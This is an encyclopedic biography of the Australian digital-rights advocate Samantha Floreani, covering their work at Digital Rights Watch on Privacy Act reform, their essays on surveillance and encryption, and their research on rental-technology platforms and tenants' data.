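# Samantha Floreani: Australian digital-rights advocate and writer

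## Career: from technology education to digital-rights advocacy and research

Samantha Floreani is an Australian digital-rights advocate and writer in Melbourne, also known by its Aboriginal name, Naarm. They are doing a PhD at Monash University on the technology that landlords and real estate agents use. They also write essays and columns, and *Samantha Floreani*, a page on the magazine Kill Your Darlings' website, summarises their subjects as power, social norms and technology. In 2020 they joined Digital Rights Watch, a small charity that campaigns on privacy, surveillance and online freedom. They started as campaigns officer, became program lead and then head of policy, and have since left the staff.

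Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination, as they apply to digital technology. The term covers disputes as varied as whether police may search a person's phone call records, how much information rental apps may request from applicants, and whether websites may require a face scan for entry. Digital Rights Watch's concerns include privacy and security, personal data, oversight of those who use data, and journalism.

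The charity came out of one such dispute, over a 2015 Australian law that makes telecommunications companies keep metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when, for police and other agencies to consult. Its first chair, Tim Singleton Norton, recalled in Digital Rights Watch's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) that opponents of the law met to join forces, and that this meeting led to the charity's founding in 2016. Its backers at launch included the consumer group CHOICE, the software consultancy Thoughtworks, the New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties and public figures such as the human rights lawyer Julian Burnside. Singleton Norton stepped down in 2020, and the human rights lawyer Lizzie O'Shea has chaired the board since.

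Digital Rights Watch is a small organisation. In July 2026 its *Our people* page listed two campaigners and seven board members, one of whom, Tom Sulston, was also head of policy. Its money comes from donations and philanthropic partners. Its *Our supporters* page names the Minderoo, Oak and Susan McKinnon foundations among these partners, along with two technology companies that have a commercial interest in privacy, Apple and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

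Much of the charity's work, and of Floreani's, concerns the Privacy Act 1988, Australia's main federal law on how organisations collect, use and protect personal information. The Act matters more than a similar law might elsewhere because Australia has no federal bill of rights. However, its small business exemption excludes most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less. (Private health providers and firms that trade in personal information are among the exceptions.) Many real estate agencies are small enough to be exempt, even though an agency may hold the identity documents, payslips and references of everyone who has applied for a flat.

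Floreani did most of her policy work during the government's long review of the Act. O'Shea told Jillian York, in an interview for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, that nobody had meaningfully updated the Act in the decades since 1988. She said a first round of reform had brought a few small changes, and she expected a second. She also said Australians still had no right to make a company delete their data and had fewer rights in this area than Californians or Europeans.

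### Code Like a Girl

Floreani studied politics at university, where they noticed how large a part technology played in people's lives, according to *Sam Floreani*, a 2019 profile by the Northern Territory Government. They moved to a data science degree and wrote their first line of code on the first day. The experience left them feeling inadequate and out of place. They kept going because of the other women in technology they met through Code Like a Girl, a social enterprise that tries to bring more women into the industry.

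Floreani began working with Code Like a Girl in 2017 and was its program director by 2019. They coordinated coding camps for young women, organised events and analysed data on the organisation's social impact. They also gave talks. In a testimonial on Floreani's page at the speakers' agency Speaking Out, Lisa Sennett of the Northern Territory's Department of Corporate and Information Services recalled that they had spoken to teenagers and then to women from a range of careers on the same day, and had discussed gender socialisation with humour.

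At this stage, Floreani focused on who gets to build technology. Surveillance and data collection do not come up in the 2019 profile.

### Into privacy, 2020 and 2021

In May 2020 Floreani joined Digital Rights Watch as campaigns officer. The organisation introduced them to its supporters as someone working "at the intersection of feminism, human rights and technology", with interests ranging from gender equity in the industry to privacy. Floreani was still studying, now for a postgraduate qualification in data science.

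Floreani took up privacy campaigning just after the federal government released COVIDSafe, an app that logged contacts between phones so that health officials could trace infections. Advocates who proposed a less centralised design were accused of not taking the pandemic seriously. In *The rhetoric used to harm your digital rights*, an essay published three years later in the literary magazine Overland, Floreani (2023) described those months and recalled the first time someone accused them of not caring about children's safety. They were new to the work, and the accusation came during a professional conversation about end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. They had no answer ready. The essay gives only a campaigner's side, but it is Floreani's fullest account of learning to campaign.

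During the same period they had a second job at Salinger Privacy, a consultancy founded by Anna Johnston. From 2004 its staff advised clients ranging from start-ups to government agencies, according to the OECD's profile page *Anna Johnston*. In 2024 the firm combined with Helios, according to IAPP's *Anna Johnston, CIPP/E, CIPM, FIP*, and the business is now called Helios Salinger. Much of such a consultancy's work is privacy impact assessments, which clients commission to study what a new system will do with people's information before they start using it. The firm also trains staff and assesses algorithms and the risk that someone could re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data.

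Floreani was Salinger Privacy's privacy and technology specialist. No published biography gives dates for the job, but they were writing for the firm by September 2020. A November 2020 entry in Salinger Privacy's *Videos podcasts media* gives them that job title and lists their discussion with a podcast host about whether internet-connected toys make good Christmas presents. They wrote two more articles for the firm in 2021, and the last, from September, is the latest dated evidence of the job. The job therefore overlapped with their work at Digital Rights Watch for a year or more. On its undated donation page, *Thank you for taking action*, Digital Rights Watch described its board and staff as volunteers who did the work outside their regular jobs. If that was still the arrangement in 2020, Floreani would have needed another income.

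Salinger Privacy's *Paying for privacy* (2020), an essay from those first months, is the best evidence of how Floreani's earlier interest in equality turned into an interest in privacy. The IAPP, the trade association for privacy professionals, noted it under the heading *Why it's time to say no to pay-for-privacy models*. Some companies were then considering whether to let users pay to avoid data collection. Twitter was looking at subscriptions, and Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook had said in 2018 that a complete opt-out from tracking would have to be a paid product. Floreani objected that privacy is already harder for poor people to keep. People who depend on financial or social support have to disclose more to get it, and phones with better security cost more. Leaving Facebook is easy for some people but hard for those who rely on it to reach relatives overseas or other LGBTQ+ people. Floreani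 argued that charging for privacy would worsen these inequalities and make privacy a luxury.

Floreani also objected that a customer who pays to opt out removes only one record, which has little value by itself. Companies earn their money from patterns across millions of records, and removing one leaves those patterns as they were. The scholar Shoshana Zuboff named this business model surveillance capitalism, in which companies collect data on people's behaviour and use it to predict or influence them. Floreani concluded that privacy is a collective good, and that privacy law should address the harms of analysing people in bulk and depend less heavily on whether a given item counts as "personal information".

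The argument about patterns is the harder of the two to answer. A concession rate for people on low incomes would partly address the complaint about cost, but it would do nothing about the patterns unless a very large share of users took it up. Floreani noted that an iPhone cost two to three times as much as an Android phone, and that a 2013 study found the average smartphone owner would pay about $5 for privacy, but they didn't estimate how many people a fee would shut out. Their habit of asking who is least able to protect themselves plainly comes from the earlier job, and they continued to see privacy as something people hold in common.

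Their two 2021 articles for Salinger Privacy were more practical. In June they and Johnston wrote about assessing the privacy risks of algorithmic decisions. The September article, on when and how organisations should ask people their gender, combined the two halves of Floreani's career. Accurate data on gender can help designers serve people of all genders, but a careless question on a form can put people off at the start.

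### The regulator and the Privacy Foundation

The biography in IAPP's *Samantha Floreani* lists senior policy analyst at the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner and board member of the Australian Privacy Foundation among their past positions. It gives no dates for either, and no dated record of Floreani in either post has been found, so it is unclear where the two posts fit in this history. The order of the list does not establish which came first.

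The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC) regulates privacy, information security and freedom of information in the state of Victoria's public sector, which includes government departments and councils but not companies. Its policy staff explain the law to the bodies that have to follow it. For example, the policy team wrote the *Freedom of Information Guidelines* (2025) to accompany the state's Freedom of Information Act 1982, and revised them in May 2025 to add artificial intelligence examples to the definition of a "document". Nothing connects Floreani with the guidelines, but they show the sort of work the team does.

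The Australian Privacy Foundation is a voluntary group that has lobbied for privacy since 1987 and is often critical of regulators, according to its own description on the Datasphere Initiative's *Australian Privacy Foundation* page. Its board members do much of the work themselves, including taking calls from journalists and running committees on subjects such as health records and surveillance. The board list in the foundation's *Contact Points* does not include Floreani, but the list is undated and seems to come from another period.

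Including the work at the consultancy and the charity, Floreani had now dealt with privacy law in four roles: adviser to organisations that must comply with it, analyst at a regulator (few advocates in the field have worked at one), board member of a volunteer lobby group, and paid or unpaid campaigner.

### Program lead and head of policy

By July 2023 Floreani was program lead at Digital Rights Watch. The earliest dated document to give them that title is O'Shea, Floreani and Jordan's *Submission to the Senate Inquiry into the Worsening Rental Crisis* (2023). Written submissions to parliamentary committees were a regular part of the job. The same month, the charity sent another to the Victorian parliament, O'Shea and Floreani's *Submission Inquiry into Renting and Housing Affordability in Victoria* (2023).

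The rest of Floreani's work was public advocacy. In *Digital Rights / Digital Wrongs*, a talk at PyCon AU, a conference for users of the Python programming language, Floreani (2023) spoke to programmers about privacy law reform, surveillance, online safety and encryption, and asked them to join in. The biography for the talk describes a career spent "fighting for fairness in tech", first on gender equity and then on human rights. Floreani also gave television and radio interviews, and in October 2023 Triple R's *Rent-Tech* (2023) listed them as part of the team behind Byte Into It, a technology programme on Melbourne community radio.

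Floreani was later promoted to head of policy. No public source gives the date, but it must have been after the 2023 conference, when they were still program lead. The IAPP and Speaking Out biographies, both undated, list head of policy as Floreani's current position. The IAPP biography lists the same areas of work as before: privacy law reform, online safety and resistance to surveillance technologies.

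### The PhD and the present role

Those two biographies are out of date. Digital Rights Watch's July 2026 staff list named Sulston as head of policy and did not include Floreani. The charity's *2020 digital rights advent calendar* (2020) has an author biography, evidently rewritten later, that describes Floreani as an activist, writer and PhD student and lists no position at the charity.

It is unclear exactly when Floreani left, but it was before July 2026 and probably before February 2025. On 8 February 2025, the hosts of a Melbourne radio show introduced them as a digital rights advocate and PhD student, in an episode listed by the Queer Podcasts Network (2025). This suggests they had left by then but does not prove it, because Floreani often omits their job title. The author note under the August 2023 Overland essay, for example, gives no title, although they were program lead at the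 time.

Floreani is a doctoral student at Monash with the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a national research centre funded by the Australian Research Council. The PhD was under way by January 2025, the date on Andrejevic and Floreani's *The Machine-Readable Renter*, an information sheet for interview participants. ADM+S Centre's *Samantha Floreani* gives the thesis title as "The political economy of real estate technologies and housing injustice in Australia". The thesis continues the work on renters' data that Floreani began at the charity, this time through interviews. They put out a public call for participants in ADM+S Centre's *How is rental tech changing the way we rent?* (2025).

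The supervisors are Mark Andrejevic and Jathan Sadowski. Andrejevic is a professor of media at Monash who studies data mining and online monitoring. He also sits on the board of Digital Rights Watch, so Floreani kept a tie to the charity after leaving its staff. Sadowski studies the political economy of technology. The policy library APO lists a report on the collection of tenants' data that he and Floreani wrote with others. Floreani and Andrejevic have promised the renters who take part in the interviews a summary of the results in mid-2027.

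## Policy and advocacy work at Digital Rights Watch

The review of the Privacy Act ran through almost all of Floreani's time at Digital Rights Watch and is an example of how the organisation works to change laws. A Coalition government started the review in 2020, and Labor inherited it after the 2022 election. At each stage the Attorney-General's Department published a paper and invited written submissions, and Digital Rights Watch responded every time. In February 2023 the department released its final report, with 116 proposals, and invited one more round of submissions.

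Floreani, as program lead, told the press that the report was bolder than expected. A few months earlier, hackers had stolen customers' records from the telephone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank, and Parliament had responded by raising the Act's fines. The breaches gave campaigners a simple argument for further reform, since hackers can't steal data that a company never collected.

### The guide and the submission

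In March 2023, Floreani told members of the public in *How to write a submission to the Privacy Act Review* that a one-page letter was enough and that they did not need to become experts in privacy law (Floreani, 2023). The aim was to show that "real people care about privacy reform", and readers could mention it if they had been through a data breach. Digital Rights Watch also provided an online tool for writing a submission. The guide listed groups whose submissions readers could endorse, including Salinger Privacy, where Floreani had worked.

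Letters like these add little to the legal analysis but, like signatures on a petition, give a minister some evidence that voters care. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* page reports about 900 written submissions across the whole process, but it's unclear how many the guide prompted.

Two weeks later, Digital Rights Watch sent its own comments, *Submission to the Attorney-General’s Department on the 2022 Report* (2023), which made 18 recommendations. The submission lists Floreani as the contact but names no author. It was less favourable to the report than her press comment had been, and argued that the report often put privacy second to commercial interests.

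### What the campaign asked for

Both documents began with data minimisation, which means collecting only the personal information a task requires and keeping it no longer than necessary. Digital Rights Watch pointed to the recent breach at the lender Latitude Financial, where some stolen records were up to ten years old.

Digital Rights Watch also wanted a wider definition of "personal information". The Act protects only personal information, so the definition sets the scope of every other rule. A company can track someone across the internet and treat them differently without learning their name. Digital Rights Watch wanted the Act to cover anyone a company can single out in this way, along with technical data and guesses, such as a platform's prediction of a user's politics or sexuality. This was a more modest request than Floreani's in 2020, when she wanted the law to rely less on the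 term, and a drafter could carry it out.

Another demand was a "fair and reasonable" test, which would require organisations to handle data fairly even when the customer had clicked "agree". Floreani argued that people can hardly take part in modern life without giving out personal information, so the burden of protecting it should fall on those who collect it. Digital Rights Watch supported the test but saw a loophole. One proposed factor was whether an organisation reasonably needed the data for its functions, and a data broker, a firm that buys and sells personal information, could meet it because its whole function is to collect data. In its submission, Digital Rights Watch asked the government to make clear that meeting this factor alone would not be enough, and to apply the test to police.

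Floreani and the organisation called for an end to the small business exemption. The exemption covered about 90% of Australian businesses according to the guide, and more than 95% according to the submission, which used the government's estimate. These figures don't measure how much information each business holds, so a lawn-mowing business with forty customers counts the same as a rental agency with thousands of applications on file. The submission proposed a grace period of no more than 12 months and more money for the federal privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), to help small firms adjust.

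Finally, the campaign wanted people to be able to sue. Someone whose information a company had mishandled could complain to the OAIC but had few ways of getting compensation. A direct right of action would let them go to court over a breach of the Act's principles, such as a failure to keep data secure. The campaign also asked for a statutory tort, which would let people sue separately over serious invasions of privacy, including some by people or bodies the Act didn't cover.

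A person caught in three data breaches is worse off than a person caught in one, but can rarely prove which company caused which harm. In its submission, Digital Rights Watch therefore suggested a minimum payment and cited California, where the law sets damages of $100 to $750 per person for each incident. This would make it much easier to sue, but companies might resist because the total could be very large. The Latitude breach affected 14 million people, so $100 each would come to $1.4 billion if they all claimed.

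The organisation wanted to ban trading in personal information, which the report would have allowed with consent. It also feared that the report's proposed privacy code for children would push websites to verify users' ages, for example with identity documents or face scans. Sites would then collect more information about everyone in order to protect children's privacy.

### What Parliament enacted

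According to Furse and Saunders (2024), the government "agreed" or "agreed in principle" to 106 of the report's 116 proposals. The bill it introduced in September 2024 covered 23 of the 25 legislative proposals to which it had fully agreed, but kept the small business exemption, which it had agreed only in principle to end.

Parliament passed the bill on 29 November 2024, alongside the ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Ford's *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms* lists the bill's main contents: the statutory tort, new enforcement powers for the OAIC, a mandate for the children's privacy code, and a duty to disclose some automated decisions. The tort applies only to intentional or reckless invasions of privacy, so it offers little to someone whose data a company merely stored carelessly, a case the direct right of action would have covered.

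In its *Submission to the Attorney-General's Department* (2024), which names O'Shea and not Floreani, Digital Rights Watch had called the tort and the children's code a good first step. It asked for a timetable for the remaining reforms, warning that they might never come without one. It also objected to new offences for doxxing, the publication of someone's personal details to expose them to harassment. The offences had skipped the long consultation that the other reforms went through, and the organisation feared that prosecutors could use them against activists who share an executive's email address.

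Almost two years after the first bill, on 31 August 2026, the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, released a draft of a second and allowed 18 days for comments. The draft contains several changes the campaign sought in 2023.

| Change sought in 2023 | 2024 Act | 2026 draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Wider definition of personal information | No | Yes |
| Fair and reasonable test | No | Yes |
| Statutory tort for serious invasions of privacy | Yes | Already law |
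| Direct right to sue for breaches of the Act | No | No |
| End of the small business exemption | No | No |
| Right to have data erased | No | Only against large digital platforms |
| Ban on trading personal information | No | No, but trading requires consent |

The right to erasure is narrower than the one the government accepted in 2023. Thomsons' *A further stage of privacy reform* explains that it would apply only to online services with group revenue of at least $500 million or an average of at least 2.5 million Australian users a month. The fair and reasonable test partly closes the loophole that worried Digital Rights Watch, because an organisation's functions are only one of seven listed factors and none is decisive.

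It is hard to say how much credit the charity deserves for this. The draft's language about singling people out closely matches the charity's request, but it also follows recent OAIC rulings. The government said it wanted to legislate by the end of 2026, but in early December the bill still appeared to be a draft, with no public report that it had reached Parliament.

The small business exemption, which covers about 2.5 million businesses by Pinsent Masons' count, may last for some time. In *Privacy reset on a deadline*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs expects the draft to be "the furthest that the government is willing to go". Anti-money-laundering rules have already narrowed the exemption slightly. Since July 2026, real estate agents and some other professions have had to verify their clients' identities under these rules, and Dynamic Business' *New anti-money laundering laws could get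 your business fined over privacy, too* reports that small firms now risk Privacy Act fines as a result. Because that risk arises from the identity checks, it may do little to protect a rental applicant's payslips.

### The objections from business

The most detailed objections to the 2026 draft come from lawyers who advise companies. In *A new era for privacy*, Rountree, Guyot and colleagues (2026) write that the fair and reasonable test has so many factors, with no fixed weights, that a company could not be sure it was complying. They ask for at least two years to prepare, and note that the government had published no estimate of what the changes would cost. They also doubt that the already stretched OAIC could issue guidance in time.

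Under the draft, a company that works out something sensitive about a customer, such as their health or religion, would count as having collected that information and would need consent. To illustrate the uncertainty, Rountree and colleagues ask whether a shop that sells someone maternity clothes and then advertises more of them has inferred that the customer is pregnant.

Vagueness is a real drawback, although it partly comes from writing a rule that companies cannot get around by rewording a consent form. The request for more time is easy to grant. The complaint about cost is strongest for small firms, which have no compliance staff, and this is where the 2023 campaign was weakest. Digital Rights Watch replied that the Act requires only "reasonable steps", which can be lighter for a small business, but it did not estimate what those steps would cost a café or a plumber. A narrower demand,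 to extend the Act only to the kinds of small business that hold sensitive files, would have been easier to defend and would still have covered real estate agencies.

### The Overland essays

The government agreed with much of the privacy law reform. Floreani met much more hostility on encryption and surveillance, and wrote about both for Overland.

In early 2022, before the election, O'Shea and Floreani published *Online safety begins with participation*. They advised Labor, then in opposition, to set itself apart by adopting already proposed policies that would support a broader idea of online safety. A bolder step, they wrote, would be to oppose new surveillance powers, facial recognition and attempts to weaken digital security. Their premise was that these measures make people less safe, contrary to how governments usually present them.

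The August 2023 essay is about why that argument is so rarely heard. Floreani says the quickest way to end a debate is to make critics sound sympathetic to something indefensible, for example by suggesting that anyone who questions the scanning of messages wants children to suffer. Floreani traces this habit to the 1990s, when the cryptographer Tim May predicted that opponents of privacy would invoke terrorists, paedophiles, drug dealers and money launderers.

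Floreani's first example is COVIDSafe, the contact-tracing app. During 2020 politicians called the pandemic a "Team Australia" moment and a time for trade-offs, which made objections to the app sound disloyal. Floreani says that many critics wanted the app to work, and that ignoring them made it less effective. The essay doesn't show that a more private design would have traced more infections. Floreani is more persuasive in arguing that the far right used the with-us-or-against-us mood to recruit for its "freedom rallies", and that the left lost its hold on the idea of freedom.

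The second example is the 2015 metadata law, which led to the founding of Digital Rights Watch. Ministers promised that agencies would use the records only against the most serious crimes, such as terrorism. By 2016, Floreani writes, more than sixty agencies had applied for access, including councils that wanted to chase fines. In 2021 the Ombudsman, who checks how agencies use such powers, found that every agency it investigated had accessed metadata without proper authorisation. By 2023 officials were using metadata to check whether welfare recipients were in a relationship. The Ombudsman's finding and the welfare checks are much better evidence that the promise failed than the number of applicants, since applying did not guarantee access.

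The third example is client-side scanning, which some governments have proposed as a way around end-to-end encryption. Software on the phone checks a private message before the app encrypts it. Floreani objects that weaker security makes everyone less safe, including children.

### The case for access

Police and the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, base their case on a problem that the essay mostly leaves unanswered. If a messaging company cannot see what its users send, it cannot find or report images of child abuse, and police cannot get the messages by serving a warrant on the company. Client-side scanning could compare pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and ignore everything else. The Commissioner's office has said that it does not want companies to build back doors into encryption, but that encryption does not excuse them from dealing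 with abuse on their services. Police also have an argument for keeping metadata, since investigators often learn of a crime months later, and by then a company might have deleted the records that would have given them a first lead.

Floreani acknowledges that the crimes are grave, but does not say how investigators should find abuse images on an encrypted service. The point about weaker security also applies more to back doors than to scanning, which leaves the encryption itself intact. The greater danger with scanning is that whoever controls the list of fingerprints can add to it. The metadata law is useful evidence of this danger, because agencies have used the power it gave them well beyond its original purpose. Police have shown that access is useful, but have given little reason to trust that it would stay limited. For metadata, a warrant requirement and tighter limits on use would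 meet much of Floreani's complaint while keeping records available for serious cases, but the essay does not discuss that option.

The essay is also weak as an account of how people argue. It calls the strategy of the officials who made these accusations "blatantly dishonest" without naming any of them. Some are surely cynical, but a detective who says that encryption protects abusers may simply believe it, and readers learn little about why someone would.

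### Arguments and power

Floreani concludes that better arguments will not be enough. The organiser James Clark had told Floreani that the digital-rights movement was stuck where the climate movement had been some years before, still trying to persuade people with research and logic. Clark drew on the climate campaigner Bill McKibben's point that facts can win an argument, but winning a fight takes power. Floreani also quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, who warned against assuming that "being correct is in itself a strategy". Floreani proposes that digital-rights groups join with other movements, such as those for climate action, LGBTQ+ rights and prison abolition. Floreani takes heart from the Luddites, the textile workers who rebelled against exploitative machinery and whose name their enemies turned into an insult.

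The March 2023 guide had already applied a little of this by putting the number of people taking part ahead of their expertise. The fate of the small business exemption also supports the essay. In a 2020 OAIC survey, almost three-quarters of Australians wanted the Act to cover exempt organisations, and the government agreed in principle, yet neither bill removed the exemption. Public agreement had little effect while nobody could hold ministers to account for inaction. However, the fair and reasonable test did get into the 2026 draft after years of submissions, and the quickest change, the higher fines of 2022, followed a data breach rather than organising by a movement. An alliance with prison abolitionists might also alienate some of the moderate voters and small-business owners whose support the cause would need to end the exemption, a risk that Floreani does not discuss.

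## The campaign on renters' data

The charity Digital Rights Watch estimates that about two-thirds of real estate agents are exempt from the Privacy Act as small businesses. Since 2022, Floreani has campaigned on what those agents do with renters' data, first at the charity and now as a researcher.

Much of this data passes through rent tech, the online platforms that handle rental applications, tenant assessment, rent payments and repairs. The agent or landlord chooses which platform the renter uses. The Australian Housing and Urban Research Institute (AHURI), an independent research organisation, has counted 57 such platforms in Australia, according to *Rental platform unnecessarily collected the data of millions of Australians* (Taylor, 2026). In Victoria, 45% of renters and 58% of landlords use rent tech, according to Consumer Policy Research Centre figures in Cyber Daily's *Rent tech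 ruse* (2025).

### One renter's data, from application to inspection

The most detailed public account of an online rental application comes from a ruling on 2Apply, one of the most popular platforms. Carly Kind, the federal Privacy Commissioner, made the ruling in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into IRE Pty Ltd (Privacy)* (2026). Renters followed a link from the agent and created a profile. The default form asked for their gender, the names and ages of any dependants, two years of jobs and addresses, the breed of any pet and the registration of any car. They also needed 60 points of identification. A passport or driver's licence was worth 40 points, and a payslip or electricity bill was worth 20.

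Renters gain some convenience because they can use one profile for many applications. Agents get a complete file, and the platform gets a customer for its other services. The main danger is a data breach, and every copy of the data adds to the risk. 2Apply deletes an unsuccessful application after 60 days, but by then the agent may have downloaded it, and an exempt agent has no duty under the Privacy Act to delete it.

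Software may then assess the application, which saves agents time. It may check that the application is complete, compare the renter's income with the rent, or give the renter a score. In the 2023 submission that Floreani co-signed, O'Shea and colleagues recount that the platform Snug drew criticism in 2022 for scoring renters with data it had taken from Facebook, Airbnb, Uber and LinkedIn. Sophia Maalsen of the University of Sydney warns in the university's *Algorithms now assess rental applications* (2026) that platforms rarely disclose their criteria or how they calculate a score, so a renter can't correct a mistake that loses them a home.

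A successful applicant may then have to pay rent through an app. The consumer group CHOICE reviewed privacy policies in *RentTech platforms have your data, whether you like it or not*, which lists bank account and credit card details among the data that the payment app Ailo collects. Rental Rewards, another payment service, also collects information on people's preferences and interests. Landlords gain because the renter often pays the processing fee. Victorian agents must offer a free way to pay, but O'Shea and colleagues write that some mention it only when a renter asks. They also repeat a story about renters whose free option was to carry cash to an office across the city.

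Some agents also tell renters to request repairs through a payment platform, even when this costs the renter money. The platform's log of requests helps agents keep track of jobs and can help a renter prove that a landlord ignored a leak. But it also records the renter's complaints, which could count against them when they next need a reference.

Inspection photographs give the agent evidence of the property's condition, but they can also show a renter's belongings. They matter most when a tenancy ends in a dispute about damage. Agents increasingly use AI to lodge their evidence, according to *New rental reforms give tenants more power* (Worsfold, 2026), a CHOICE article on Victorian changes that help tenants contest dubious claims.

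### The 2022 column and the submissions

Floreani wrote about renters' data in the Guardian on 4 October 2022, soon after the Optus breach. The column's opening, reproduced in WRE News' *A real estate agent data breach would be devastating for renters* (2022), describes a renter who is uneasy about handing over bank statements and years of employment history but complies because someone else will say yes and get the house. Floreani also wrote that application platforms increase the risk of a breach, and noted that the most popular one, Ignite, belonged to REA Group, majority-owned by News Corp.

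The point about the other applicant is important because privacy law often relies on people to refuse requests they dislike, and a renter who refuses loses the flat to someone else, at no loss to the agent. The warning about a breach was also timely. Later that month, a breach at Harcourts, a large real estate chain, put renters at risk of identity theft and scams.

Digital Rights Watch turned the argument into policy proposals in four submissions, one to South Australia in November 2022 and one each to Victoria, New South Wales and a federal Senate inquiry in July 2023. The Senate inquiry allowed so little time that the charity mostly sent in work it had already done, including the Victorian submission, which made eight recommendations. These included requiring renters to opt in to an app before an agent can use it to manage their tenancy, and having agents promote free ways to pay. In the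 recommendations on automated assessment, O'Shea and colleagues suggested that platforms lodge their algorithms with a regulator for approval, explain each decision and give renters a way to appeal.

The campaign's main demand in the Privacy Act review was data minimisation, which in renting means that agents collect only the information they need. A payslip, for example, can show that an applicant can pay the rent without revealing every purchase, as a bank statement would. Digital Rights Watch wanted each state to set a standard list of application questions. O'Shea and colleagues argued that agents would benefit too, because many collect too much only because they lack a clear rule, and an agency with fewer documents has less to lose in a breach.

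Digital Rights Watch recommended a ban on online forms that let applicants fill in the rent themselves. Victorian law barred agents from soliciting bids above the advertised rent, but such forms can get around this. If a flat is advertised at $500 a week, a nervous applicant may type $550 without the agent asking for more. Digital Rights Watch also suggested what it called a simpler solution, a rule that nobody may pay more than the advertised rent.

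The simpler solution is better, since an applicant who can't edit the form can still offer more by phone. But when twenty people want a flat and none may outbid the others, the agent has to choose on other grounds and will want more information about each applicant. Limits on rent bidding therefore work best alongside limits on data collection.

The proposal for a government-run application platform is harder to reconcile with data minimisation because it would put many renters' files in one place. O'Shea and colleagues argued that the platform would apply the rules consistently and give the state useful figures on rents. But governments do not always run such systems themselves. Victoria, for example, had hired Snug to build the application portal for its affordable housing scheme.

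### Evidence from surveys and interviews

The Victorian and Senate submissions drew on a national survey that CHOICE published in April 2023. It found that 41% of renters had felt pressure from an agent or landlord to apply through a third-party service, and 60% were uncomfortable with the amount and type of information collected. Among young renters, 21% reported that someone had used a score to assess them. The real share could be higher, because renters may not know they have been scored.

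The share of respondents who report discomfort depends a good deal on who is surveyed. It was 91.7% in a survey by the Tenants' Union of New South Wales, perhaps because people in touch with a tenants' union are more likely to have had trouble with an agent.

CHOICE also found that REA Group's privacy policy allowed it to use personal data for targeted advertising. The company replied that it did not use rental applications in this way, and that it made money from renters' data only by connecting their utilities and running background checks for agents. The reply may well be accurate, but the policy is so broad that renters have to trust the company on this.

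*Implications of tenant data collection in housing* (Maalsen, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed report for AHURI, is the fullest research on the subject so far. Floreani and their supervisor Sadowski are among its eleven authors. The first phase examined the data that agents and social housing providers collect and how they use it, partly through interviews with property managers and software developers. The second compared federal, New South Wales and Victorian law with rules in the European Union, the United States and Singapore.

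The results are more favourable to the industry than Floreani's columns are. Property managers told the researchers that platforms made it easier to comply with the law, for example by deleting tenants' data automatically after 30 days. Some deliberately recorded less at the application stage. The managers were describing their own compliance, so they had a reason to be generous. Other managers kept data in case they had to make an insurance claim. That problem is specific and probably fixable, and Maalsen and colleagues want insurers to make clear what they require.

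Maalsen and colleagues also take the industry's claimed benefits seriously. Renters could carry one profile between platforms, and standard forms could reduce the data each agent requests. Software designed and tested to counter an agent's prejudices could help do so. Social housing providers already use automated screening to find the applicants in greatest need. Most of these benefits for private renters are still possibilities and depend on regulation that mostly does not exist yet.

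Maalsen and colleagues found that software checks, scores and shortlists applicants, while a property manager makes the final decision. This offers some protection, but a manager who reads only the top ten of eighty ranked applications has left most of the decision to the software. Companies keep their systems private, so how the ranking works is often unknown. The researchers could not tell whether a typical score came from a few simple rules or a complex neural network. The study therefore identifies discrimination as a risk but does not measure it.

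The researchers' proposals include several that Floreani had made at Digital Rights Watch, such as standard forms and an end to the small business exemption. They go further than she did on algorithms, suggesting that governments might need to ban automated tenant assessment until general rules are in place. They are more cautious about data minimisation, because a short form can prevent renters with an unusual history from explaining it. They propose a space for a personal statement, which software would not be allowed to assess.

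### The exposed documents and the 2026 column

Days after the AHURI report came out, the Guardian reported that seven platforms had left millions of rental documents accessible to outsiders. Alvaro (2026) explains in *Open inspection* that the platforms stored leases, passports, payslips and other files at web addresses a stranger could guess, without requiring a login. Most had done little since learning of the problem. Floreani told the Guardian it was "appalling" that most companies had done nothing for months.

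One platform, Inspection Express, replied that search engines could not find its customers' documents and that it had introduced links that expire. Expiring links are an improvement, but keeping documents out of search results does not stop a stranger from guessing their addresses. The investigation showed that criminals could have taken the documents but did not show that any had. It still undercuts the idea that platforms are a safer place for renters' files than an agent's inbox.

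Floreani's next column appeared on 2 February 2026, the same day as the investigation. In the opening, given in QOSHE's *Why should renters like me have to trade away our privacy* (2026), Floreani asks whether readers would trade their privacy and security for housing, and contrasts the companies' assurances with the years for which the documents had been exposed. Floreani had warned in 2022 that agents and platforms were an accident waiting to happen, and could now point to a specific failure that the companies had been slow to fix.

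Floreani's PhD interviews, with results due in mid-2027, should add renters' accounts of how the platforms affect what the ADM+S Centre calls "housing justice". Interviews can uncover experiences a survey misses, such as giving up on a flat to avoid an app, but they won't show how common those experiences are, because people with a bad experience are more likely to volunteer.

### The 2Apply decision

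Kind opened an investigation into 2Apply in March 2025. Her decision, dated 1 April 2026 and published three weeks later, covers the five years from the platform's general release. 2Apply had processed more than 8.5 million applications by the end of that period. Its operator, InspectRealEstate, had too large a turnover to qualify for the small business exemption.

Kind first considered whether the company needed all the information it collected. She reasoned that an agent assessing an application needs to establish who the applicant is, whether they can pay the rent, and whether they are likely to look after the property. She then went through the default form item by item and rejected most of the company's reasons for collecting the information.

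| Information | The company's reason | Kind's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Housemates may have a preference | The listing can state it |
| Bankruptcy | Shows whether the applicant can pay for the whole lease | Proof of income is enough |
| Visa expiry | Shows whether the applicant can keep to the lease | Does not establish ability to pay or care for the property |
| Bond or rent assistance | Lets agents offer support | Increases the risk of profiling and discrimination |
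| Vehicle details | Parking | Only needed from the successful applicant, if at all |

The company also argued that it needed the information to improve its form. Kind called this circular, since a company could justify any question by saying that the answers helped it write more questions.

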